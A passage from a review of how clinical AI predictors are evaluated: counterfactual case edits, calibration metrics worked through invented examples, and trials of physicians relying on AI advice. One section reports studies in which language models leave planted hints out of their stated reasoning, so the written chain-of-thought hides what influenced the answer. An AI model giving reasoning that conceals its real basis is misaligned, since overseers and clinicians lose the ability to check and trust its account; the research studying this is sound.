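In *Beyond Accuracy*, the same three researchers, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), tried a harder test on the same questions and models. They asked each model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, and the answer stayed the same. Language models did all the judging. The target answer was always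 the first alternative on the list, which may sometimes have been impossible to reach with a small change.

They also added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex, which changed 20.3% of answers. It is hard to know how much of this was bias, because the added sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 whenever a case didn't begin with an age, even if the case described a newborn.

### The dispute over written reasoning

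These experiments are part of a wider dispute about chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that someone must verify this text before it can explain an answer. They require the stated steps to affect the conclusion, the conclusion to depend on those steps and not on a hidden reason, and the text to include every critical factor. They also ask that the reasoning be sound.

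They examined 1,000 recent papers that use chain-of-thought and estimated that 21.7% rely on it as a true account of how the model works. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 (40%) did. Their evidence that this trust is misplaced includes experiments in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of the paper, arguing that an explanation that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result. They told small models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and when a model switched to that answer, at least 80% of the explanations didn't mention the professor. They then replaced those explanations with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in some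 tests, and in 60% for one model given a different kind of hint, so the explanations had influenced some answers even though they omitted the hint.

The researchers also let the models try repeatedly. With up to 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one explanation. This suggests that the model could report the hint, but a doctor who reads only one explanation may not see it mentioned.

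Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. If p(question, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning).

Here "hinted reasoning" is what the model writes after seeing the hint. These two measurements are the same as changing the record while keeping the summary fixed, and swapping summaries while keeping the record fixed. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so part of the hint's influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

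This is a good argument against the view that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it is less reassuring for a reader, who still doesn't learn about a hint if the text conveys its influence without stating it. The same could happen in a clinical summary through leakage, or through a choice of facts that favours one conclusion. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful, not that all reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

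The two papers agree more about deletion tests than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote "144 = 12 × 12" while working out the square root of 144. It still answered 12 after researchers deleted that step, perhaps because it had also memorized the fact. Barez and colleagues explain that a model may reach the same answer another way when a step is removed, so a deletion test can miss the step's real influence. Deleting or rewording a step may also leave text unlike anything the model would normally write. If the model then changes its answer simply because the text is strange, the test can suggest an influence that the step didn't have.

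Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same point about redundancy for medicine in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They write that removing one step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or just repeated something still in the text. The obvious remedy is to delete related facts together, as in the last row of the invented patient's table.

Some researchers intervene inside the model instead of editing text. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, which they treat as concepts. They removed the concepts that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. A large overlap between the concepts active in the two cases made a large drop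 only 8% more likely, and some concepts that did affect the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. The questions weren't medical, but the result is a reason not to judge a summary by how well its topics match what a predictor seems to represent.

Defenders of chain-of-thought also argue that a model can't solve some difficult problems without writing out the steps, which would make the text part of the calculation. Barez and colleagues agree that this may be true of some tasks and want researchers to test it for each task. In a two-stage pipeline, the text is necessary in at least one sense, because the second stage can't start without a summary.

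### What carries over to a two-stage pipeline

A model that reasons and answers in one pass still has access to the question while it answers, so it can write one argument and base its answer on another. A predictor that receives only the summary has no access to the record, so the record has no direct effect on its prediction.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) shows how much access to the original input can matter. The researchers tested 12 models on tasks with an intermediate text that fully determines the answer. In one task, the model fills in a marking checklist for a student's answer to a chemistry question, and the final score is the sum of the marks. After a model had written its checklist and score, the researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the score again. The model could still see the original question and the student's answer.

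On three of the four tasks, requiring the answer to match the text both before and after the edit lowered the match rate by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points. The models often seemed to follow their own text until the researchers edited it. The largest model had the biggest drop on a task that involved predicting the output of a short computer program. Its answer matched its own written steps 74% of the time but the edited steps only 17%, probably because it could work out the output from the program itself.

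Most of the problem disappeared when the models passed the checklist to a separate program that calculated the answer. Training the models to follow edited text also helped substantially, but stronger instructions helped only a little. The models followed edits that introduced errors more readily than edits that corrected them, although a doctor who wants to fix a mistake needs the model to follow corrections.

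A side channel, such as the codes in the system built by Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, could weaken a doctor's corrections in the same way. A bottleneck removes this problem, but the predictor is still harder to check than a program that adds up marks. No exact rule gives the correct risk after creatinine changes from 1.9 to 1.1, so researchers can usually check only the direction and rough size of the change in predicted risk.

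Several other problems also apply here. When several facts in a summary carry the same information, deleting one of them may barely change the prediction, even if the predictor relies on that information. A language model used as the predictor can also infer a missing fact from general knowledge, for example by assuming poor kidney function in a patient with severe shock. The summarizer still sees the whole record, so a hidden influence can still affect what it writes. The predictor built by Fan and colleagues also writes out its reasoning before it gives a score, and the dispute over chain-of-thought applies to that text too.

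In other respects, pipelines are easier to test than the models in these studies. A small effect of an edit can show up as a change of a fraction of a percentage point in the predicted risk, but it might not change an exam answer. If the predictor is a logistic regression on an embedding, as in many of these systems, the same text should also give the same risk every time, so random variation won't be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

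Even so, no published study appears to have put a summary-based clinical predictor through this set of tests. Jiang and colleagues looked for tests of whether stated clinical reasoning causes a model's output, and found only the one by Afolabi and colleagues. Their review wasn't exhaustive, since a single reviewer screened the sources. It leaves out Matton and colleagues' tests on medical questions, but those also used exam questions.

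The nearest work on hospital patients is *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025), which uses the notes of 1,001 intensive-care patients from the Boston database. The researchers cut each discharge note down to what staff knew on admission. They then changed one detail at a time, such as a heart rate from 89 to 120, to produce 166,731 altered notes covering six vital signs, age, gender and ethnicity. Eight language models predicted death and length of stay from the original and altered notes. The researchers measured how often the predicted risk moved in the expected direction and whether it kept rising as a vital sign got worse. The models differed substantially in how consistently and proportionately they responded, and ordinary accuracy scores didn't show those differences.

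The expected directions come from fixed ranges, which won't suit every patient. For example, a systolic blood pressure of 125 counts as worse than one of 95, although a doctor treating someone in shock would usually be glad to see it rise to 125. The study also had no summarizer. Clinicians wrote the original notes, and the models predicted directly from them.

Researchers could adapt this design by changing the measurements in a record, generating a new summary, and recording both the summary and the predicted risk. If the heart rate changed in the record but not in the summary, the error would be in the summarizer. If the summary included the new heart rate but the predicted risk stayed the same, they would need to examine the predictor.

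## Whether the predicted probability is right

A predictor can adjust its estimate in the right direction for every fact in a summary and still return the wrong probability. It may correctly raise the predicted risk when creatinine rises, but a doctor deciding whether to move someone to intensive care also needs to know how large the risk is.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a summarizer describes each of 1,000 patients as either stable or deteriorating, and every description is true. Two predictors, A and B, use the summaries to estimate each patient's risk of death. The numbers in this example are invented.

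| Summary | Patients | Deaths | Observed rate | Risk from A | Risk from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 800 | 40 | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Deteriorating | 200 | 60 | 30% | 30% | 60% |

The simplest check compares the average prediction with the death rate. Here 10% of the patients die. A's predictions average 10% and B's average 24%, so B's are much too high. But a useless predictor can pass this check. One that gave stable patients 11.25% and deteriorating patients 5% would also average 10%.

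A stricter check compares predicted and observed rates within each risk group. Researchers often plot the two against each other as a calibration curve, or reduce the gaps to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group) × |average predicted risk − observed rate|.

For B this is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, and for A it is zero. Real predictions take many values, so *ViSTA* (2026) sorts patients into ten equal-width bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%.

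A third method fits a straight line to the log-odds:

observed log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds.

Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. B has an intercept of −1.24 and a slope of 0.98, so its predicted risks are too high throughout but have about the right spread. A slope well below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with the high risks too high and the low ones too low.

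The Brier score is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) × sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is a patient's predicted risk and yᵢ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. A scores 0.080 and B scores 0.106. Even A can't reach zero, because a patient given 30% either dies or survives. A predictor that gave everyone 10% would score 0.090, so B does worse than a predictor that can't tell any two patients apart.

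The AUROC shows none of this. It is 0.72 for both A and B, because both give deteriorating patients the higher risk.

### Accurate probabilities from false summaries

Now suppose the same patients have less truthful summaries. Every "deteriorating" summary gives the same reason, that staff started a vasopressor, but this is false for 100 of the 200 patients. Perhaps staff only considered the drug, and the summarizer recorded it as given.

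Predictor A was trained on summaries with the same fault, so it still predicts 30% for this text. Sixty of the 200 patients still die, and the Brier score remains 0.080. A is therefore perfectly calibrated, although half of its high-risk summaries give a false reason. B was badly calibrated even though all its summaries were true.

Calibration and fidelity are independent, because calibration compares predicted risks with outcomes, while fidelity compares the summary with the patient's chart. A hospital can measure calibration without reading the chart, and fidelity without knowing whether the patient survived. If it has tested only calibration, it can't tell a doctor whether a vasopressor mentioned in the summary appears in the chart.

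### After a clinician corrects the summary

Correcting the false summaries can make the calibration worse. Suppose that 45 of the 100 patients who received the vasopressor die, as do 15 of the 100 who did not receive it but whose summaries wrongly list it. Clinicians find all the errors and delete the drug from the second group's summaries, which now read like those of stable patients. Predictor A then gives this group a 5% risk of death, although 15% of them die.

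| Patients | Number | Risk before correction | Risk after correction | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a vasopressor | 100 | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Summary wrongly reported one | 100 | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Stable | 800 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Every summary is now true, but the predicted risks add up to 75 deaths and 100 patients die. Patients with corrected summaries die at three times the predicted rate. The Brier score still improves slightly, from 0.080 to 0.079, because the corrected text separates the patients better, which outweighs the loss of calibration. A hospital that tracked only the Brier score would miss the problem. Refitting the predictor on corrected summaries would give risks of 45% and about 6%, and a Brier score of 0.076.

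Designers who invite clinicians to edit summaries need to test calibration again on the edited text. The test should use clinicians' real edits, because clinicians will miss some errors and will probably correct the surprising ones most often.

Some edits also add facts that no record contains. The invented patient's predicted risk fell to 20% after the doctor added a remark about the sedative. But that gave the doctor no reason to think that 20% of such patients die, because the predictor had probably seen few summaries with a similar remark. A hospital could check whether the risks predicted after edits are accurate by storing both versions of each summary with their predicted risks and comparing those risks with what happened to the patients. No such test appears to have been published for any summary-based system described so far.

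### Probabilities that language models state

Designers can get a probability from a language model by asking it to write a number or by reading off the probability it assigns to the answer "yes". If the model wasn't trained on outcomes, neither number is necessarily related to how often patients die. *ViSTA* notes that a model's tendency to favor one answer over another can produce extreme probabilities and large calibration errors.

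In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data. The tasks were to predict whether a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and whether an emergency patient in Boston would need intensive care within 24 hours. They trained the trees on each hospital's own patients. The language models were given 1,500 cases from each hospital and no training. In one version, they were also given up to five similar patients with their outcomes.

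| Model | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with similar patients | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Locally trained trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

Answering 50% for every patient would score 0.25. On the discharge task, GPT-4 did no better than that and GPT-3.5 did much worse.

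The Brier score is a poor measure of calibration by itself. In the intensive-care results, GPT-3.5 scored far better than GPT-4, although it ranked patients barely better than chance. This is probably because few patients needed intensive care, and a model that gives nearly everyone a risk close to zero scores well on a rare outcome. The calibration curves are clearer evidence. The curve for the trees lay almost exactly on the diagonal, where predicted and observed rates match, while Brown and colleagues describe both language models as heavily miscalibrated.

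The comparison favoured the trees, especially on the discharge task. Many of that task's inputs came from logs of staff activity in the record system, and the researchers had selected them because they were useful to the same kind of tree model. Both language models are also old. *LLMs for clinical risk prediction*, an earlier study by Rezk, Cabanillas Silva and Dahlweid (2024), reports a more basic problem with GPT-4. When asked for a patient's risk of delirium, the model often replied that it had too little information to give a number. The three researchers worked for a company with a competing product.

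Newer models rank patients much better. In *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 predicted death in hospital from the first day's notes with an AUROC of 0.908 without training for the task, compared with 0.880 for the best older text model trained for it. But a higher AUROC doesn't mean the probabilities are more accurate. Five clinicians reviewed the reasoning behind a sample of predictions, and in 8 of 60 false alarms at least one of them found inappropriate confidence.

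A model can rank patients by risk accurately and still predict probabilities that are far too high. In October 2026, Lee, Sha and colleagues (*MedJev*, 2026) tested a language model with 9 billion parameters that returns a probability directly, without writing text. They had adapted it on notes from the Boston hospital but had not trained it to predict these outcomes. Using patients' records 24 hours after admission, it predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926, slightly above the 0.902 of a tree model trained on 1,000 local patients. However, its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while 2.6% of the patients died.

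The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286, exactly the difference between the average predicted risk and the observed death rate. The two match only when underestimates in some risk bands don't offset overestimates in others, so the model's predictions were too high in nearly every band. The same model was well calibrated on medical exam questions, with an ECE between 0.03 and 0.06 on three of the four sets, but this doesn't guarantee that its predicted risks of death are well calibrated.

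*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, found that the models' outputs varied substantially from one prompt to another. It advises caution in treating uncalibrated outputs as risks. A calibration result for one prompt may therefore not hold after a designer rewrites the prompt.

### Training a model to be less overconfident

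In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the probabilities during training. They trained a language model for medical text to predict an outcome from doctors' discharge notes, then froze it. They fed the model's embedding of each note to 32 small classifiers and averaged their predictions. When training these classifiers, they added two terms to the usual penalty for wrong predictions.

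The first term applies to individual patients and uses an uncertainty score, which is 1 when the predicted risk is 50% and falls to 0 as the risk approaches 0% or 100%. The penalty is large when this score is low and the prediction is wrong.

The second term uses similar patients. For each note, the software finds the 100 or 200 training patients with the closest embeddings and calculates q, the share of them who had the outcome. It then pulls the prediction towards q. This amounts to replacing the patient's own outcome y, which is 0 or 1, with the target

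t = (y + wq) / (1 + w),

where the weight w is largest when the neighbours' outcomes are evenly mixed. With the published settings w is never above 0.01, so the target moves at most about 1% of the way from y to q.

The next table gives the Brier scores for BioGPT, one of the three language models tested in the paper. The last column, which isn't from the paper, gives the score for predicting the average risk r for every patient, which is r × (1 − r).

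| Outcome | How common | Ordinary training | CURA | Average risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 1.71% | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 2.50% | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.74% | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

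CURA improves every score, and the AUROC for death within 7 days also rises, from 0.852 to 0.892. But in all five rows, CURA still scores worse than a prediction that gives every patient the same risk. That constant prediction would be useless for choosing which patients to watch, but its better score shows that CURA loses more through miscalibration than it gains by telling patients apart.

The predicted probabilities are probably off because of the usual penalty itself, which Wang and colleagues weight by class. Designers commonly use such weights to make errors on a rare outcome count for more, which pushes predicted risks above the true rates. Wang and colleagues compared CURA with two established methods, but both average several predictions, which doesn't correct for the weighting. A simple adjustment to local outcome rates might have been a stronger comparison.

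They also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the outcome to whom the model had confidently assigned a risk below 10%. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. False reassurance is a useful safety measure, but a model that overestimated everyone's risk would also do well on it.

### What the summary-based systems report

For most systems that predict from a written summary, the published results don't show whether the probabilities are right. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues report AUROC and three other measures for RASPER, none of which tests calibration. Ji and colleagues set out AUROC, recall and average errors as the measures for Record2Vec. Demirel and colleagues give their main results as AUROC and AUPRC, both of which depend only on the order of the predicted risks.

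TimeSRL predicts a whole number from 0 to 6, so it has no probability to calibrate. Fan and colleagues could still check whether people with a predicted anxiety score of 4 have an average actual score of about 4. The mean absolute error they report doesn't show this, because it treats predictions that are too high the same as predictions that are too low.

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) describes ClaMPAPP, the most similar system with calibration results, which was built to diagnose appendicitis in children. A language model reads a clinical narrative and fills in a table of named findings, such as temperature and appendix diameter. Software discards impossible values, and a tree model predicts from the table, so the intermediate text is a form rather than a summary. The narratives were also artificial, because the researchers generated them from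 the hospital's tables.

ClaMPAPP ranked the children almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982. Its calibration intercept was −0.060, close to ideal, but its slope was only 0.513. With that intercept and slope, predicted risks of 5% and 95% correspond to actual risks of about 17% and 81%. A doctor who sent home every child with a predicted risk below 5% would miss more cases of appendicitis than predicted, even though the form was readable and the ranking excellent.

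### Recalibration on local patients

Miscalibration of this kind is often easy to repair. The usual method, Platt scaling, takes patients whose outcomes are known and fits two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

For predictor B, a = −1.24 and b = 0.98. With these values, the formula changes B's predictions of 15% to 5% and 60% to 30%, which lowers its Brier score from 0.106 to 0.080. The AUROC stays at 0.72 because the formula keeps patients in the same order whenever b is positive.

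Lee and colleagues used this method to reduce their model's ECE for death in hospital from 0.286 to 0.007. They also report that 50 labelled patients were enough to reduce it to about 0.03. This second result is less impressive than it sounds because, at a death rate of 2.6%, a model that gave everyone a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.026. A random 50 patients would include only one or two deaths, which is enough to show that death is rare but not how the risk differs between patients the model rates as high-risk and the rest.

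Any text written from a predicted probability also depends on recalibration. In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, the language model's average predicted risk was 21.3%, while about 6.0% of people developed the disease within a year. Platt scaling brought the two much closer. The system generates a risk category and a written report from the predicted risk, so without the correction its reports would have been based on risks that averaged more than three times the observed rate.

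Recalibration changes only the predicted probability. If the invented patient's hospital finds that 15% of patients with a predicted risk of 32% die, it can make the system display 15% instead. The four sentences about creatinine, lactate and blood pressure will stay the same, as would any false mention of a vasopressor.

It also adds a step that the summary doesn't describe. The same four sentences could come with a predicted risk of death of 32% at one hospital and 15% at another, and a doctor couldn't find the reason in the text. Designers could at least display the observed death rate among past patients with similar predictions.

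### Other hospitals and particular groups of patients

A calibrated predictor can become miscalibrated just because the outcome is rarer in a different group of patients. In the MIMIC-IV data that Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues used, 53.5% of patients were readmitted, partly because the researchers excluded everyone with only one recorded visit. In the sample that Lee and colleagues drew from the same hospital, 20.5% were readmitted within 30 days. If the two groups differed only in how common readmission was, a calibrated prediction of 60% in the first would correspond to about 25% in the second.

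Record2Vec ranks patients well at new hospitals, but this doesn't show that its probabilities are also right there. Ji and colleagues designed it partly to reduce the calibration work needed at each site. But their main transfer test uses no outcomes from the new hospital, so the probabilities can't be recalibrated to it, and their smallest adaptation test uses 16 labelled patients. If 10% of patients die, a group of 16 would include only one or two deaths on average.

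The average can also hide errors in particular groups. In the example with the false vasopressors, the predicted risk of 30% matched the overall death rate of the 200 deteriorating patients, but half of them had a death rate of 45% and the other half had a rate of 15%. The same could happen with older and younger patients, or with men and women.

*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* reports that Lang1, a group of language models trained for hospital use, was well calibrated on all five of its tasks after further training on outcomes. For readmission, the model also performed above chance in every patient group the researchers compared, with moderate variation. Performing above chance is a much weaker requirement than calibration, and predictor B would meet it easily.

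Brown and colleagues tested fairness across race, sex and age, and found GPT-4 the fairest model overall. Their measures compare error rates and the share of patients flagged in each group, so they don't show whether men and women given a 30% risk have the outcome equally often. GPT-4 also predicted poorly for everyone, which makes it easier to treat groups equally.

A hospital can recalibrate the predicted probabilities separately for each group if it has enough outcomes. But if the groups are defined by age and the summary in a two-stage pipeline omits the patient's age, the recalibration step has to take it from the record. Age then affects the displayed risk through a side channel that bypasses the summary. This is harmless if the system shows the doctor the patient's age and the size of the adjustment.

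## Whether clinicians judge better with the summary

Even an accurate risk estimate of 32% is useful only if it helps the doctor make a better decision. To find out whether a summary helps, researchers have to test it with clinicians, but most of their experiments so far have used other kinds of explanation.

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known of these in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states short descriptions of patients whose breathing had failed, each with a chest x-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of them also saw heat maps, which highlight the parts of an x-ray that influenced the model. The table shows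 the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have done nothing or may have undone more than half the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heat maps made the bias visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians' performance still didn't recover.

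Heat maps also add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. With heat maps added, it was 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Defenders of written summaries can reply that a heat map shows which parts of the input influenced a prediction, but not what information the model extracted from them. A doctor can check a statement like "lactate rose from 2.0 to 3.4" in the patient's record and discover that it is false. This is an advantage only if doctors check such statements and change their decisions when they find a mistake.

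### Liking the text and understanding the model

Many studies only ask clinicians what they think of an explanation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that a language model wrote about a heartbeat classifier. Eleven agreed that the reports increased trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Such a survey can't show whether the reports would help cardiologists diagnose patients.

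People can also misjudge how much a summary helps them. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, gave eight physicians summaries of heart-failure patients' notes alongside the full record. Seven said the summaries would save them time, but the physicians averaged 9.45 minutes to answer 19 questions about a patient with the summary and 10.30 minutes without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

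Simulatability is a harder test. In studies of explanations, it means how well a person who has seen the explanation can predict the model's output. (Lipton used the word differently.) A researcher could hide the invented patient's 32%, show a doctor the four-sentence summary and ask her to guess the number. The researcher could also ask what the model would predict if creatinine had stayed at 1.1. A doctor who had learned from the summary what determined the prediction should do well on both questions.

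The evidence on prose explanations is mixed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Martens and colleagues that took numbers showing how much each input influenced a prediction and turned them into short stories. People understood the model's reasoning much better from the stories than from the numbers, but they didn't agree with its predictions more often.

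Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Quality Without Usefulness*, which used language models instead of people as readers. The readers saw forecasts of one household's electricity use and guessed which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They were right 41.7% of the time with figures on the inputs and the model's past errors, and 39.2% when they also had a well-written explanation. Explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of the study's five tasks, and they seemed to make readers less likely to notice when abnormal inputs made a prediction unreliable. Human readers might do better, and guessing the size of an error is not quite the same as guessing the prediction.

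Simulatability doesn't guarantee good decisions either. If a predictor gave everyone on a vasopressor a risk of 90%, a doctor could soon guess its output perfectly, but she would learn nothing new about her patient from it.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A doctor relies on a model appropriately if she accepts its correct advice and rejects its incorrect advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA, a language-model system that links its answers to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians rated whether each linked source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

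That average combines two kinds of behaviour. The next table includes only the decisions in which only one of the two, CORA or the physician, was right at first.

| | Accepted the advice | Rejected the advice |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 110 | 61 |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 17 | 31 |

The physicians accepted CORA's advice 64.3% of the time when it was right (110 of 171) and rejected it 64.6% of the time when it was wrong (31 of 48). A physician who always accepted the advice would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and one who always rejected it would score the reverse.

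Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether people rely on a model appropriately when the model is more accurate than they are. On the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right about 87% of the time, so the physicians might have done better by copying all its answers. Anything that makes people follow such a model more often will tend to raise their average accuracy, even if they also accept more of its mistakes.

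Chanda and colleagues then compared decisions where the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer with decisions where the physician thought none did.

| | Some support | No support |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Rejected wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA, physicians corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their right answers. When they found no support for a wrong answer, they nearly always rejected it.

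The comparison has weaknesses. A physician whom CORA had already convinced may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to rate them separately. The study included only 48 cases in which CORA gave wrong advice to a physician who was right. No group saw CORA's answers without sources, so the study can't show whether the sources helped overall.

The same pattern would be a problem for a written summary. The sentence about rising lactate would seem to support a predicted risk of 60% just as well as one of 32%. A doctor could check the sentence, find it true and become more confident in a number that is far too high.

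### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

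The physicians with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points overall and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis. These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice, so the harm in the flawed cases was probably greater. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have done on their own.

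*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, tried to reduce the problem. Three of the six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations again contained errors. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmark tests, and for each case they saw a numerical rating and a traffic light based on three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the benchmark information and the case ratings separately, but the result suggests that an independent check on advice can help. A summary could also include one, such as VeriFact's label for each statement.

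Doctors don't always defer to bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases and advice from a model that performed worse on complex patients. Physicians who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the model. Those who got less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time, so leaving more of the reasoning to the doctor didn't improve the decision.

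### Whether prose persuades more than a number

People would probably find a fluent paragraph more convincing than a bare number. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Even very short advice can be persuasive. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported judgements of whether a measurement was above or below 25%. They changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced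 one in 38.

Marusich and colleagues compared a prediction alone with a prediction and a written explanation, but their 320 participants were members of the public. Each participant judged either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also read GPT-4o's explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

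The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction. In a further analysis, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as agreement with right ones. Extremely persuasive wording didn't make people follow the AI any more than neutral wording did, which matters because clinical summaries are usually neutral in tone. In Lukassen and colleagues' study, language models acting as readers also became more confident when they received extra text, whether or not it was useful.

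In radiology, the effect of an explanation seems to depend on its form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.

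| Format of advice | Advice correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with brief reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognize the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. The reasoning also came with more accurate advice, though an analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning. It had no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this comparison left out some cases where AI could have made the most difference.

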